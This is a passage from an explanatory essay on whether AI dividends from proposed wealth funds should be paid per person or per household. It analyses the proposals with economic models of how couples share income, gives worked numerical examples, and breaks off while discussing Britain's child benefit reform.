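# Should AI dividends be paid to individuals or households?

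## AI dividends and three choices about who is paid

An AI dividend is a regular payment to the public that comes out of the profits, taxes or shares of companies that build and run artificial intelligence. Thomas Paine proposed something similar in 1797, a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50 to compensate every person for the private ownership of land. Alaska has for decades paid its residents a share of the returns on its oil fund. Supporters of an AI dividend similarly argue that because AI systems learned from books, code, songs and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced, part of what those systems earn belongs to everyone. Other supporters worry that AI may take away many people's wages and leave them needing another source of income.

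Most of the 2026 debate over AI dividends concerned where the money should come from and how much there should be. Who should receive it got much less attention, even though most people live with someone else. A government can send one payment to each person or one to each household. The choice affects how much a family gets and may affect which members can spend the money without asking. The same question arises if governments hand out compute credits (rights to use a set amount of AI computing) instead of cash.

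### How much, and from what

The yearly payments under discussion range from a few dollars to very large sums. The smallest is based on a TechSpot report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, in talks that were still largely conceptual. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time, so the stake would be worth about $43 billion. If the government paid out 5 percent of that each year, every American would get about $6 a year.

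Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a much larger stake. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and networks inside them, or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half the company. A public fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, enough to pay each person more than $1,000 a year directly.

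It isn't obvious where the cash would come from. The bill bars any distribution that would require the fund to sell its shares, which seems to leave only the dividends that the companies pay. But Munis (2026) pointed out in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. When a reporter asked Sanders about this, he said, "We will see what happens." He had no cosponsors, and Munis thought the bill was unlikely to become law.

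The largest sums come from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the US government charges fees for permits to run AI computing and robots, and gives most of the money to adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Each adult gets $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed two members of the team, confirms that the $1 million is a yearly figure. Adults outside the US and China get an average of $1,200 a year at first.

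Paying $1 million a year to each of today's roughly 267 million American adults would take $267 trillion a year, around eight times what the US economy now produces. The figure only makes sense within the scenario's own growth forecast, in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. It is better read as a share of that forecast economy than as an alternative to Sanders's $1,000.

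The proposals also differ in what they hand over. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, sort them by how much control citizens get over capital, which here means the machines and company shares that produce income. From least control to most, their order is:

- Philanthropy, where the owners of robots choose to give some of their income away.
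- Universal basic income, where the government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
- Sovereign wealth funds, where the state owns shares and distributes the returns. The state can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a firm moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital, where the government gives people assets of their own, such as shares, and people cast the votes themselves.
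- Universal basic capital with kill switches, where each citizen owns some piece of valuable equipment and can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

Trammell and Ho care about control for a political reason. Workers can strike, and some historians of democracy think this helped them win the vote and the welfare state. If robots do all the work, people who live on a cash payment have no comparable way to press a government that stops sending it. Trammell and Ho also give a counterargument, which is that rich countries continue to support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

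Sanders's fund and OpenAI's proposed wealth fund fit the middle of this list. The dividend in *AI 2040* is closer to a basic income, since adults receive cash funded by government fees.

Trammell and Ho write about citizens on one side and states and firms on the other, and don't discuss households. But their ordering matters here because the household option gets harder to apply as recipients gain control. An agency that sends cash to one partner this month can send it to the other next month by changing a record. A share has a registered owner, who casts the vote and, in principle, keeps the share after the couple separates. A household is not a legal person and cannot own anything, so a government that gave shares to "households" would have to pick one or more people in each home to hold them. Trammell and Ho also mention limits on selling the assets or borrowing against future payments,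 to keep people from impoverishing themselves. Such limits would also cap what a partner could pressure the owner into signing away.

### The wording on recipients

Hardly anyone has written down a rule for who would be paid. Sanders's bill, the proposal closest in form to law, provides for "direct payments to the American people" along with health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". Under that wording, Congress could spend all the money on hospitals, or pay it out per person, per household or per tax return. Sanders seems to intend payments per person. His office's release refers to "everyone in America" and the bill's findings list Alaska's dividend "per person", but neither would bind Congress.

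The description of who would be paid has already changed in the retelling. Munis wrote that the cheques would go to every American, while Gizmodo wrote that "taxpayers" would receive them. These are different groups. Most children pay no income tax, and a married couple who file jointly send in one return.

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One of the ideas is a Public Wealth Fund, through which "every citizen" would share in the gains from AI. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage, including the suggestion that returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Read literally, this includes a newborn citizen and excludes a permanent resident who has worked in the country for thirty years. It is unclear whether OpenAI intends either.

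The only prominent mention of households comes from the Trump administration's side. NOTUS, in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, reported in June 2026 that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about acquiring shares. One unnamed person familiar with the talks said that the returns could go to public purposes, "such as distributing a dividend payment to all American households". Reuters, in *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026), repeated the phrase but said it could not immediately confirm the report. American politicians often say "households" when they mean "everybody", so this is weak evidence that anyone in the government has thought about the unit of payment. Munis also cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather use AI shares to fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that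 a 2025 law created for children. That would pay individuals, though only young ones.

Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed a programme called an AI dividend. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes his policy memo, which describes direct payments that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The money would come from a tax on AI use, equity in the leading AI companies and changes to the tax code. Axios describes the recipients only as "Americans" and does not specify whether the payments would go to individuals or households.

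Proposals that restrict the payment to adults have the clearest wording. *AI 2040*, as quoted by Benzinga, says the dividend goes "to all American adults". The earlier *The AI Dividend* (2023) would charge companies fees on the output of generative AI and have the Department of Commerce pay out the fund every quarter "in equal shares to all US adults". The first payment would be a paper cheque, so that people notice it, and later payments would be made by direct deposit.

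### Account holder, amount rule, eligibility rule

Even "in equal shares to all US adults" leaves something open, because a husband and wife could each be owed a share and both shares could land in an account that only he can use. The word "recipient" covers three separate decisions:

- The **account holder**, or payee, is the person whose account the payment enters.
- The **amount rule** sets how much the government pays, and whether living with others changes it.
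- The **eligibility rule** settles who qualifies, including whether a partner's income counts.

People who say that a dividend should be "individual" may mean any of these. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght separated two of the meanings in their book *Basic Income* (2017). A basic income, as they define it, is paid to each person separately, and its level does not depend on the person's household. They point out that the two features are logically independent, so a government can adopt either without the other.

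A dividend scheme could give a couple one and a half times what a single person gets and send half of that to each partner. Each would have their own payment, but its size would depend on their living together. Or the scheme could count every family member at the full rate and put the whole sum into the mother's account, so that the amount is individual but one person receives all of it. The familiar arguments for individual payment often support only individual amounts or only individual accounts. Someone who worries that benefits penalise couples for moving in together is objecting to how the amount is set, which separate accounts would not change. If the worry is that a husband keeps all the money, the problem is whose account it goes into, and a larger payment would not help much if he still received it.

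Eligibility rules based on joint income can leave someone without a payment, even if amounts are set per person and paid into individual accounts. Suppose that one partner earns $200,000, the other earns nothing, and the government pays only people whose joint income is below $150,000. The partner without earnings gets no payment, but would qualify if the government looked at each person's own income. Universal proposals such as the one in *AI 2040* avoid this problem because they have no income test. Bores's version might not, since an insurance policy against job loss could reasonably pay only the people who lost jobs, or only families whose income fell.

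### Dividing $350 billion

The amount rule is the easiest of the three to put numbers on. Five percent of Sanders's $7 trillion fund is $350 billion a year. The United States has roughly 340 million people and 135 million households. An equal share for each person is about $1,030, and an equal share for each household is about $2,590. With an equal share for each of the 267 million adults, the figure is about $1,310. Here is what different homes would receive each year:

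| Home | Equal share per person | Equal share per household | Equal share per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | $1,030 | $2,590 | $1,310 |
| Two adults | $2,060 | $2,590 | $2,620 |
| One adult, two children | $3,090 | $2,590 | $1,310 |
| Two adults, two children | $4,120 | $2,590 | $2,620 |

The total cost is the same in every column. A person living alone gets two and a half times as much under the household rule as under the per-person rule. A family of four gets about $1,530 less, leaving around $650 per person. Households smaller than the average of about 2.5 people gain from a household payment and larger ones lose, so couples without children gain and most families with children lose.

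In the last column, a couple with or without children gets almost exactly the same amount from an equal share per adult as from an equal share per household, because the average American home has about two adults. Parents who heard "individual payments" and expected $4,120 would be disappointed by an adults-only dividend, which leaves single parents worst off.

A flat household payment also changes with living arrangements. Two people who move in together lose one of their two $2,590 annual payments, and a couple who separate (or tell the government that they have) gain one. The effect on anyone's decisions is probably small at this size, but it grows in proportion to the dividend. If the government in *AI 2040* divided the money for its $1 million payments equally among today's households, each would get nearly $2 million a year, and a couple would lose that much by living together. The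 government would also have to check who lives with whom, which it doesn't need to do if it pays every person the same.

None of this shows that the per-person figure is the fair one. People who share a home share its rent and heating, so four people living together need less than four times what one person living alone needs. How much that should matter depends on what the dividend is for. The think tank Capita has argued that if machines come to create wealth by improving themselves, that wealth "can't justifiably belong to any one person or company". On that view everyone is a part-owner, and owners of equal stakes normally get equal dividends whether or not they live together. Bores sees the payment as insurance against losing an income, which makes it more natural to ask what a household needs.

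The table leaves out the account holder because its figures are the same whichever member of the home gets the money. Campaigners for individual payment claim that the choice of account holder matters a great deal, and that money in a person's own account gives them more say at home and a way out of a bad relationship. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign petition, says that people gain "the power to say no" when everyone has enough to live on unconditionally, and it lists "people trapped in abusive situations" among those who would benefit. But the pledge is about an income that someone could live on, and $1,030 a year is about $20 a week. A separate payment can also shift power between partners only if the couple would not have pooled the money anyway and the person who receives it can keep control of it.

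## Models of how couples divide money

A couple pools its income if its spending depends only on how much money comes in, whichever partner receives it. If every couple did this, a family would spend the same whether the government paid both partners' AI dividends to one of them or paid each partner separately, so the choice would matter only for administrative convenience. Economists have several models of how couples make decisions, and they differ on when they predict pooling.

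The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical couple in which partner A earns nothing and partner B earns $36,000 a year. The government pays a dividend of $12,000 for each of them, so they have $60,000 altogether. That dividend is nearly twelve times the $1,030 per person that Sanders's fund might pay, but a small fraction of the sums in *AI 2040*.

### The household as one decision-maker

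The unitary model treats a couple as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Formally, the household has a utility function, which gives a score to every combination of purchases and free time, and it picks the highest-scoring combination that it can afford. The scores don't depend on who received the money. The budget depends on it only through a sum:

total to spend = A's dividend + B's dividend + earnings

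Moving $12,000 from B's account to A's leaves the total at $60,000. The couple can afford the same combinations as before and ranks them in the same order, so it makes the same choice. Income pooling follows directly. (This applies to unearned income, such as a dividend. A rise in A's hourly wage makes A's free time more expensive, and a unitary household might respond by having A work more.)

*Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions* (Chiappori and Mazzocco, 2017) describes the unitary model, which treats a couple as a single decision maker, as the standard approach until recently. The model is simple, and economists can estimate it from ordinary surveys of what households buy. It may be good enough for predicting how much more families would spend on food if the dividend doubled. It can't help decide whose account the dividend should go to, because it assumes that who receives the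 money doesn't affect how the couple spends it.

One objection to the unitary model, which treats a couple as a single decision-maker, is that only individuals have preferences. Donni and Molina (2018), in *Household Collective Models*, a bibliography of thirty years of research on couples, call the model a "holistic deviation" from normal economics, which starts from individuals. Defenders of the model therefore have to explain why two people with different wishes would act as one.

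### Why two people might behave like one

Paul Samuelson modeled a family as having a welfare index, a formula that combines its members' welfare into one number. For example, a couple might always count A's welfare at 30 percent and B's at 70 percent, and so act like a single person with those mixed preferences. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) confirm in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* that a weighted sum of two people's utilities is formally a unitary model, provided that the weights don't depend on things like who receives the income. The dispute is over whether that condition holds. If A's weight rises from 30 to 38 percent when A receives income, the couple no longer pools its income.

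Gary Becker complained that Samuelson had simply assumed the index, and in 1974 he offered the "rotten kid theorem" to explain where it might come from. In the theorem, a parent cares about several selfish children and gives money to each. The children first choose how to behave, for example how hard to work, which affects the family's income. The parent then divides that income. If the parent wants every child to do better when the family is richer, a selfish child gains by making the family richer, and so behaves as the parent would wish.

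The same reasoning can make it irrelevant which partner receives a couple's dividends. Suppose B controls the money, cares about A, and thinks A should have $18,000 of the $60,000 to spend. If both dividends go to B, B hands over $18,000. If A's $12,000 goes to A, B adds $6,000. A has $18,000 either way. But Becker's argument holds only if the person in charge is giving something to everyone else. If the government sent A both dividends, or $24,000, B would want $6,000 back, and A could refuse.

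Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1989 that Becker's conditions were not enough for the theorem to hold. Whatever the children choose to do, each child's welfare must also rise in a straight line with money, at the same rate for all of them. Otherwise the theorem can fail in ordinary cases. For instance, children who enjoy their free time will usually work too little, even though this shrinks the sum the parent has to share out. For dividends, the bigger weakness is that the theorem assumes a generous person controls the budget, while campaigners for individual payment worry mostly about couples where that person is not generous.

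The remaining defence, transferable utility, doesn't assume that the partners are generous. Suppose each partner's welfare is their own private spending plus whatever the family home is worth to them in dollars. A couple that wastes nothing will pay for a better home as long as an extra dollar of rent is worth more than a dollar to the two of them together. The couple therefore rents the same home whichever partner has more power. In the general version, an extra dollar of private spending adds the same amount to either partner's welfare, however much each already spends.

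The partners' relative power can still determine who gets the money left after the rent. A researcher who saw only the couple's total spending on rent and on everything else would conclude that the couple pools its income, even if separate payments had given A several thousand dollars more. Chiappori and Mazzocco similarly note that under transferable utility the weights in the household's formula are always equal, so they can't be used to measure relative power. A finding that the payee doesn't affect a family's overall spending is therefore weaker evidence of pooling than it seems, unless the researcher also knows who consumed what.

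### What each partner could fall back on

In bargaining models, the partners have separate wishes and divide the benefits of living together by agreement. What each can get depends on their threat point, meaning what they would have if cooperation failed. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown (1980) and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney (1981) took the solution from the mathematician John Nash. Write a and b for the partners' welfare under an agreement, and a₀ and b₀ for their welfare at the threat point. The couple chooses the affordable arrangement that makes this product as large as possible:

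(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

If both care only about money, and M is what life together is worth to them in dollars, the solution is simple. Each gets their threat point plus half of the gain from cooperating:

a = a₀ + ½(M − a₀ − b₀)

A rule that raises A's threat point by $1,000 and lowers B's by $1,000 shifts $1,000 from B to A, although the couple never carries out the threat. Bourguignon and colleagues point out that this is not a unitary model, because the function the couple maximises contains the threat points, a₀ and b₀, which change with each partner's income.

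Manser and Brown's model and McElroy and Horney's are usually read as divorce-threat models, where each partner's fallback is life after separation. In these models, the way a couple divide their money depends on who would be entitled to the dividend after they split up. Suppose B receives both dividends while the couple live together, but A would start to receive $12,000 on moving out. A's fallback is the same as if A had always been paid separately, so A's share of the family's money is the same too.

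In 1993, Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak proposed a fallback other than divorce. Most disagreements about money don't end in divorce, and a threat to leave over the grocery bill seems unlikely. In their "separate spheres" model, partners who can't agree stay married but stop cooperating. Each pays for what custom makes their responsibility, perhaps food and children's clothes for one and rent and the car for the other. Whoever receives the dividend then decides how to spend it, so paying it to one partner during the marriage can strengthen that partner's position even if the rules on separation stay the same.

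Whether a dividend is "individual" can thus mean two things to a bargaining couple, and a government can choose them independently:

| Who receives the two dividends | A's position under a divorce threat | A's position under separate spheres |
|---|---|---|
| B, both during the marriage and after separation | Weaker | Weaker |
| B during the marriage, each their own after separation | Stronger | Weaker |
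| Each their own during the marriage, B both after separation | Weaker | Stronger |
| Each their own throughout | Stronger | Stronger |

A government could create the odd-looking arrangement in the third row by accident. If it defined the dividend as belonging to an address and split it between the residents' accounts, whoever kept the home after a separation might keep the payment.

Chiappori and Mazzocco think that evidence should decide between the two threat points, divorce and noncooperative marriage, since theory alone can't. To know what divorce is worth to someone, an economist needs to know how likely they are to remarry and what bargain they would strike with the new partner. Bergstrom argued in 1996 for noncooperative marriage as the fallback, but his argument requires the couple's circumstances to stay the same, and children, promotions, illness and ageing all change them. The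 predictions of these models also depend almost entirely on the choice of threat point. Chiappori, Olivier Donni and Ivana Komunjer proved in 2012 that any division of resources that wastes nothing is the Nash solution for some pair of threat points, so assuming that couples bargain yields no predictions until someone specifies what they would do without a deal.

A fallback can matter even if nobody uses it. American couples can file their taxes jointly or separately, and Carlos da Costa and Érica Diniz found in a theoretical analysis that the option to file separately guarantees each partner a minimum level of welfare, even in couples who always file jointly. Similarly, a dividend paid into a joint account unless either partner asks for separate payment could help a partner who never asks. This depends on that partner being able to ask without fear, which some people can't.

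### When both partners pay for the same things

It makes no difference which partner's account receives the dividend as long as both partners put some of their own money into the same shared good, such as housing or the children's upbringing. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that this holds even if both partners are selfish, don't bargain and keep separate accounts.

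Suppose each partner in the invented couple benefits as much from a given percentage increase in shared spending as from the same percentage increase in their own private spending. Each then keeps paying into the shared pot until it equals their private spending. If both contribute, A's private spending, B's private spending and the pot are all equal, at $20,000 each.

If the government sends A all $24,000 of dividends, A keeps $20,000 and contributes $4,000 to the pot, while B contributes $16,000 of the $36,000 in earnings. If the government moves $2,000 of the dividends to B, A contributes $2,000 and B contributes $18,000. Both partners consume what they did before. B makes up the $2,000 that A no longer contributes because doing so is in B's own interest.

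This stops working once one partner has no contribution left to withdraw. If each partner receives their own $12,000, A spends it all privately and contributes nothing. B, who has $48,000, spends $24,000 privately and puts $24,000 into the pot. Every further dollar that the government moves from A to B then comes out of A's private spending. With these tastes, it doesn't matter which partner is paid as long as each has at least a third of the couple's income. The result therefore covers many couples with two similar wages and a small dividend, but not couples in which one partner has no earnings and only a modest dividend.

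Even for equal earners, the range in which it doesn't matter who receives the dividend may be narrow. Martin Browning, Chiappori and Valérie Lechene showed in 2010 that when selfish partners pay for many shared goods, both contribute to at most one of them, and only one partner pays for each of the others. In the separate spheres model, they have no jointly funded good if custom gives them different bills. But if who receives the dividend has no effect on the noncooperative marriage, and that marriage is the threat point in bargaining, then it has no effect on the bargain either.

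The selfish version of marriage also leaves both partners worse off than they could be. The couple above end up with a pot of $20,000 and $20,000 each to spend on themselves. Both would be better off with a pot of $30,000 and $15,000 each, because each benefits from what the other pays in. People who live together for years have plenty of chances to notice this. Chiappori and Mazzocco also doubt the model's prediction that, for every household task except perhaps one, a single partner does all the work.

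Chiappori and Naidoo point out in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that partners often can't say whose money is whose. This makes these models harder to apply to dividends. Couples may have joint savings, and what each partner could claim on divorce may be uncertain, so any figure for one partner's income includes guesses about the future. Chiappori and Naidoo therefore let each partner's endowment depend on laws, family wealth and other circumstances. They show that if prices don't vary, any spending pattern that fits their noncooperative model also fits a model of cooperative couples. So if paying one partner instead of the other changes what a family buys, that alone doesn't show whether the partners cooperate.

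### The collective model

The collective model, which Chiappori introduced in 1988, does not specify how partners reach an agreement. It assumes that each partner has their own preferences and that the couple's choices are efficient, meaning that both partners would not have preferred any one other affordable choice. *It's complicated* (2026) calls it the "workhorse model in family economics".

Efficiency has a convenient mathematical form. The couple behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the partners' welfare, subject to its budget:

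μa + (1 − μ)b

The bargaining weight μ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, A has no say, and at 1, A decides everything. In the unitary model it would be fixed, but here it can vary with prices, wages, incomes and what economists call distribution factors.

A distribution factor is something that can affect a couple's decisions without changing what the partners want or what they can afford in total. Examples include divorce law and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Whose account receives a dividend is also a distribution factor, since redirecting the same $12,000 leaves the couple's total unchanged. The rule that sets the dividend's amount is not, because it changes their budget. A government that wants to know what individual payment does for A has to separate the effect of the amount from the effect of who receives it. Paying A an extra $12,000 makes the family richer and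 may also raise μ, while moving $12,000 from B to A can only raise μ.

If the couple has no shared goods and each partner cares only about their own consumption, the model is equivalent to one in which the partners first divide their total income according to a sharing rule and each then spends their part as they like. For example, if each doubling of private spending adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the weighted sum is largest when A gets μ times the total. With shared goods, the couple first decides how much to spend on rent, heating and so on, and the sharing rule divides the rest.

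The unitary model and Nash bargaining are both special cases of this framework. The collective model reduces to the unitary one if μ never changes, if utility is transferable, or if both partners have the same preferences. This generality leaves open what moves μ and by how much. The model's one distinctive prediction is that all distribution factors change spending on different goods in the same ratio, because they all work through μ. If moving the dividend to A raises spending on children's clothes by $200 and lowers spending on the car by $100, then a new divorce law that raises clothes spending by $400 must lower car spending by $200. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *Empirical issues for the collective model*, show that without price changes, researchers can test only this proportionality unless they assume more about preferences. An experiment that changes only the account holder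 can thus reject income pooling but not the collective model.

The assumption of efficiency is open to doubt. Its defenders argue that partners know each other well and deal with each other repeatedly, so they should find any arrangement that benefits both. Some results in game theory support this, but they mostly concern interactions that go on forever. The standard models also assume that each partner knows what the other earns and saves, but an experiment in the Philippines suggests that people handle money differently when their spouse can't see it.

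### What the account holder is worth to A

To put numbers on this, suppose that A's bargaining weight is 0.3 plus 0.4 times A's share of the couple's income, and that A consumes that weight times the total. Both figures are invented. This is what A would consume each year:

| | B receives both dividends | Each receives $12,000 | A receives both dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| B earns $36,000 | $18,000 (30% of the total) | $22,800 (38%) | $27,600 (46%) |
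| B earns nothing | $7,200 (30%) | $12,000 (50%) | $16,800 (70%) |

Paying the partners individually instead of paying everything to B gives A an extra $4,800 to consume, whether or not B has earnings. The formula gives A 30 cents of every dollar the couple has plus another 40 cents of every dollar that arrives in A's name, so moving $12,000 into A's account always shifts $4,800 of consumption to A. That is 8 percent of the couple's budget when B has a job and 20 percent when B has lost it. If AI does replace most wages and dividends become the main income, the choice of account holder will determine a larger share of what each partner lives on, even if its effect on couples' behaviour stays the same.

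At the scale of Sanders's fund, moving $1,030 from B to A would give A only about $410 more a year, around 1 percent of what the couple has.

The assumed 0.4 is not far out of line with the evidence. Martin Browning and his co-authors estimated a collective model on Canadian data in 1994. According to Chiappori and Mazzocco, a wife with 25 percent of the income in a poor household received 42 percent of the spending, while a wife with 75 percent in a wealthy household received 58 percent. The invented formula gives 40 and 60 percent. But the Canadian estimates also depend on wealth, and a wife's share of the income is probably correlated with other sources of influence, such as education, so a government cheque may not have the same effect as a salary.

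In some models, unearned income does not affect a spouse's bargaining power. In *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026), a wife's bargaining power depends on her wage relative to her husband's and on whether the couple has small children. With one choice of parameters, it equals her share of their combined hourly wages. In such a model, paying a dividend into her own account would not change her bargaining power, but she would lose power if AI cut wages in her occupation and not in his.

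Under the formula, compensation can also reach a household but miss the person who needs it. Suppose A earns $24,000, B earns $36,000, and there is no dividend. A has 40 percent of the income and consumes $27,600. AI then eliminates A's job, and the government replaces the lost pay exactly, with $24,000 in dividends sent to B. The household still has $60,000, but A now consumes $18,000. Household income figures wouldn't show A's $9,600 loss. *The collective model* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) defines the "potentially compensating variation" as the extra money that would let a household give each member their old level of welfare after prices change. The compensation is only potential because the members may divide the money differently, leaving one better off and the other worse off than before. Bores's plan to pay dividends when AI displaces workers would face this problem if the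 payments went to households.

### How couples might undo the rule

All of these calculations treat a couple's decision as a one-time event. Real couples have histories and expectations, which may weaken the effect of a new payment rule.

In the full-commitment model, partners agree on a plan when they form a household and stick to it whatever happens. They might have agreed that B will handle any windfall and that A will have 30 percent of what they spend. If the government later starts to pay A directly, A puts the money into the common budget, as agreed. Only couples who get together after the change take the new rule into account, so it shifts power within couples only as new couples replace old ones. Chiappori and Mazzocco doubt that the evidence fits this pattern, but they knew of no formal test.

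Full commitment is a strong assumption for a marriage that may last forty years. Under limited commitment, partners keep to their plan only as long as neither would be better off leaving. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026), a study of European couples, describes how the plan changes when one partner would do better by leaving. That partner's weight in household decisions rises just enough to make them indifferent between staying and leaving, and the new weight carries forward.

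Suppose A's weight in the plan is 0.30, and a dividend of their own would make A as well off alone as in the relationship with a weight of 0.33. A's weight then rises to 0.33, not to the 0.38 in the table above. If A would do only as well alone as with a weight of 0.25, the weight stays at 0.30. A small dividend would not affect power in most couples, only in those already close to separating. If the partners instead struck a new Nash bargain every year, even one extra dollar in A's account would change the division.

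Chiappori and Mazzocco conclude that in most households, only very large payments or a commitment to keep paying for many years will shift power between spouses. They add that the payment helps more if the wife would still receive it after a separation. An AI dividend that Congress could cancel in any budget would therefore give her a weaker fallback than its yearly amount suggests. A permanent stake might be worth more. Alessandra Voena's 2015 model of American couples finds a similar effect for property. Once either spouse could end a marriage alone, the spouse with less power, typically the wife, gained influence where divorce law entitled her to a larger part of the couple's wealth. She did less paid work as a result.

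New couples could also offset a payment rule when they marry. Lundberg and Pollak argued in 1993 that changes in the marriage market could substantially alter a rule's effects in the long run. The simplest case is one in which future spouses can make binding agreements. Suppose the government pays a married couple's dividends to the wife. Men might then ask for something in return, such as paying less of the rent. If the agreement holds, the rule changes who receives the money without changing who benefits from it.

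In Lundberg and Pollak's case, existing couples may respond to the rule because they never agreed on anything to offset it, while new couples undo its effect. Roughly the opposite happens under full commitment from the wedding day, where existing couples ignore the rule and new couples respond to it. The results differ partly because the rules change different things. A dividend that makes single women richer gives them a better alternative to any particular marriage, and a prospective husband can't bargain that away. A rule that affects only which spouse receives the money during the marriage doesn't change single people's incomes, so it is easier to offset.

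Very few people are likely to sign a contract about an AI dividend before they marry, and courts might not enforce it. Pollak's *How Bargaining in Marriage Drives Marriage Market Equilibrium* (2017) assumes that couples bargain after the wedding and that people choose partners based on what they expect from that bargaining. If that is closer to the truth, the rule on who receives the dividend would continue to matter within marriages, and it might also change who marries whom.

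### Economic models of AI and redistribution

The economics of AI makes little use of models of how couples divide money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an economy where income moves from workers to the owners of AI and robots, and the state may pay a basic income. It treats each household as one agent with one stock of wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) gives each household a single utility function and budget, and adds any rebate from a tax on automation to that budget. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), which is mainly about how to compare computer simulations, includes a simulated government that learns how large a basic income to pay to 100 households.

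These models all use unitary households, which don't represent husbands and wives separately, so they would give the same results whether the government paid only husbands, only wives, or both.

Treating each household as a single unit is reasonable for the questions these papers address. Wossnig studies which taxes can reach AI profits that flow abroad, and how British couples divide money has little to do with that. But the approach limits what the results show about inequality. Wossnig measures the distribution of wealth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one owner has everything. Taxes on wealth lower it from about 0.63 to about 0.15 in the simulation. Sharma's basic income lowers the wealth Gini by 0.039 when the government's aim combines growth and equality. Both figures describe inequality between households, so the $4,800 that individual payment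 moves from B to A in the worked example would change neither of them.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys policies including basic income, basic capital and state-issued computing power. Its model starts with a distribution of incomes across a population and adds an equal lump sum for each person. It deliberately leaves people's preferences unspecified so that it can compare many policies in one framework, which means it does not model disagreements between partners. The paper insists that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate basic capital, since otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality, but this rule doesn't settle which partner spends the income from a share.

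A modeller could easily put two people into each simulated household and let them divide their income by a bargaining weight. Choosing the weight would be harder. With separate accounts, A would get $4,800 a year if the weight were 0.4, $1,200 if it were 0.1 and nothing if it were 0. The result for A would therefore depend almost entirely on a number that the modeller had to take from evidence on real couples.

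## Experiments and reforms that changed who was paid

A payee effect is the difference it makes when the same money goes to one partner instead of the other. For the invented couple in which A earns nothing and B earns $36,000, the effect was $4,800 a year for A under an assumed formula. Measuring it in real couples requires two otherwise similar groups, one in which A receives the money and one in which B does. If the couples in A's group spend $20 a month more on food, the payee effect on food is $20 a month. If couples pool their income, the effect is zero for everything they buy.

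### Comparing couples by what they earn

Before researchers could study experiments or reforms that changed who was paid, they compared couples by which partner had more income. Using Brazilian survey data, Duncan Thomas found in 1990 that a mother's unearned income did almost twenty times as much for her children's chances of survival as a father's. A gap that large probably reflects differences between the families as well as any effect of the money.

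If couples in which the wife earns half the income spend more on children's clothes, the reason may be that she has more say over the budget. But she is also out at work, which changes what the family buys, and she may have taken the job because she wanted more for the children. Her husband may have married her because he shared her priorities. *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Conditional Cash Transfers on Household Expenditures* (Armand, Attanasio and colleagues, 2016) raises this objection to a large body of earlier research. It applies to unearned income too. A pension depends on someone's past career, and a woman's parents may send her money because her child is ill, which would make it look as if giving mothers money harms children.

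In 1998, Martin Browning and Chiappori used price changes recorded in Canadian household surveys between 1974 and 1992 to test whether couples act as a single decision-maker. Anyone with one consistent set of preferences obeys a symmetry rule. After compensation for lost buying power, a one-dollar rise in the price of wine changes the number of cinema tickets they buy by as much as a one-dollar rise in the price of tickets changes the number of bottles they buy. Single Canadians followed this rule, but couples departed from it in the restricted way allowed by the collective model, in which prices can also shift the partners' bargaining weight. This is good evidence against treating a couple as one decision-maker, but it doesn't show whether a cheque in A's name would shift that weight, because the surveys contain no change of payee.

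Choosing the payee by lottery is the cleanest way to test whether it matters who is paid, but a lottery can still miss a real effect if the groups are small. The effect of changing who receives the money is usually much smaller than the effect of the money itself, so researchers often calculate the smallest effect they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting. At the usual significance level, this is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. With a standard error of $10 a month, researchers would probably detect a payee effect of $28 but would probably miss one of $10.

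### Britain's child benefit

Until 1977, much of the British state's support for families with children came through the father's pay, because a tax allowance for each child lowered his income tax. The mother collected a smaller family allowance, which began with the second child. Between 1977 and 1979 the government phased out the tax allowance and introduced child benefit, a payment for every child that normally went to the mother. By 1980 a mother of two received about £500 a year, around 8 percent of an average man's earnings.

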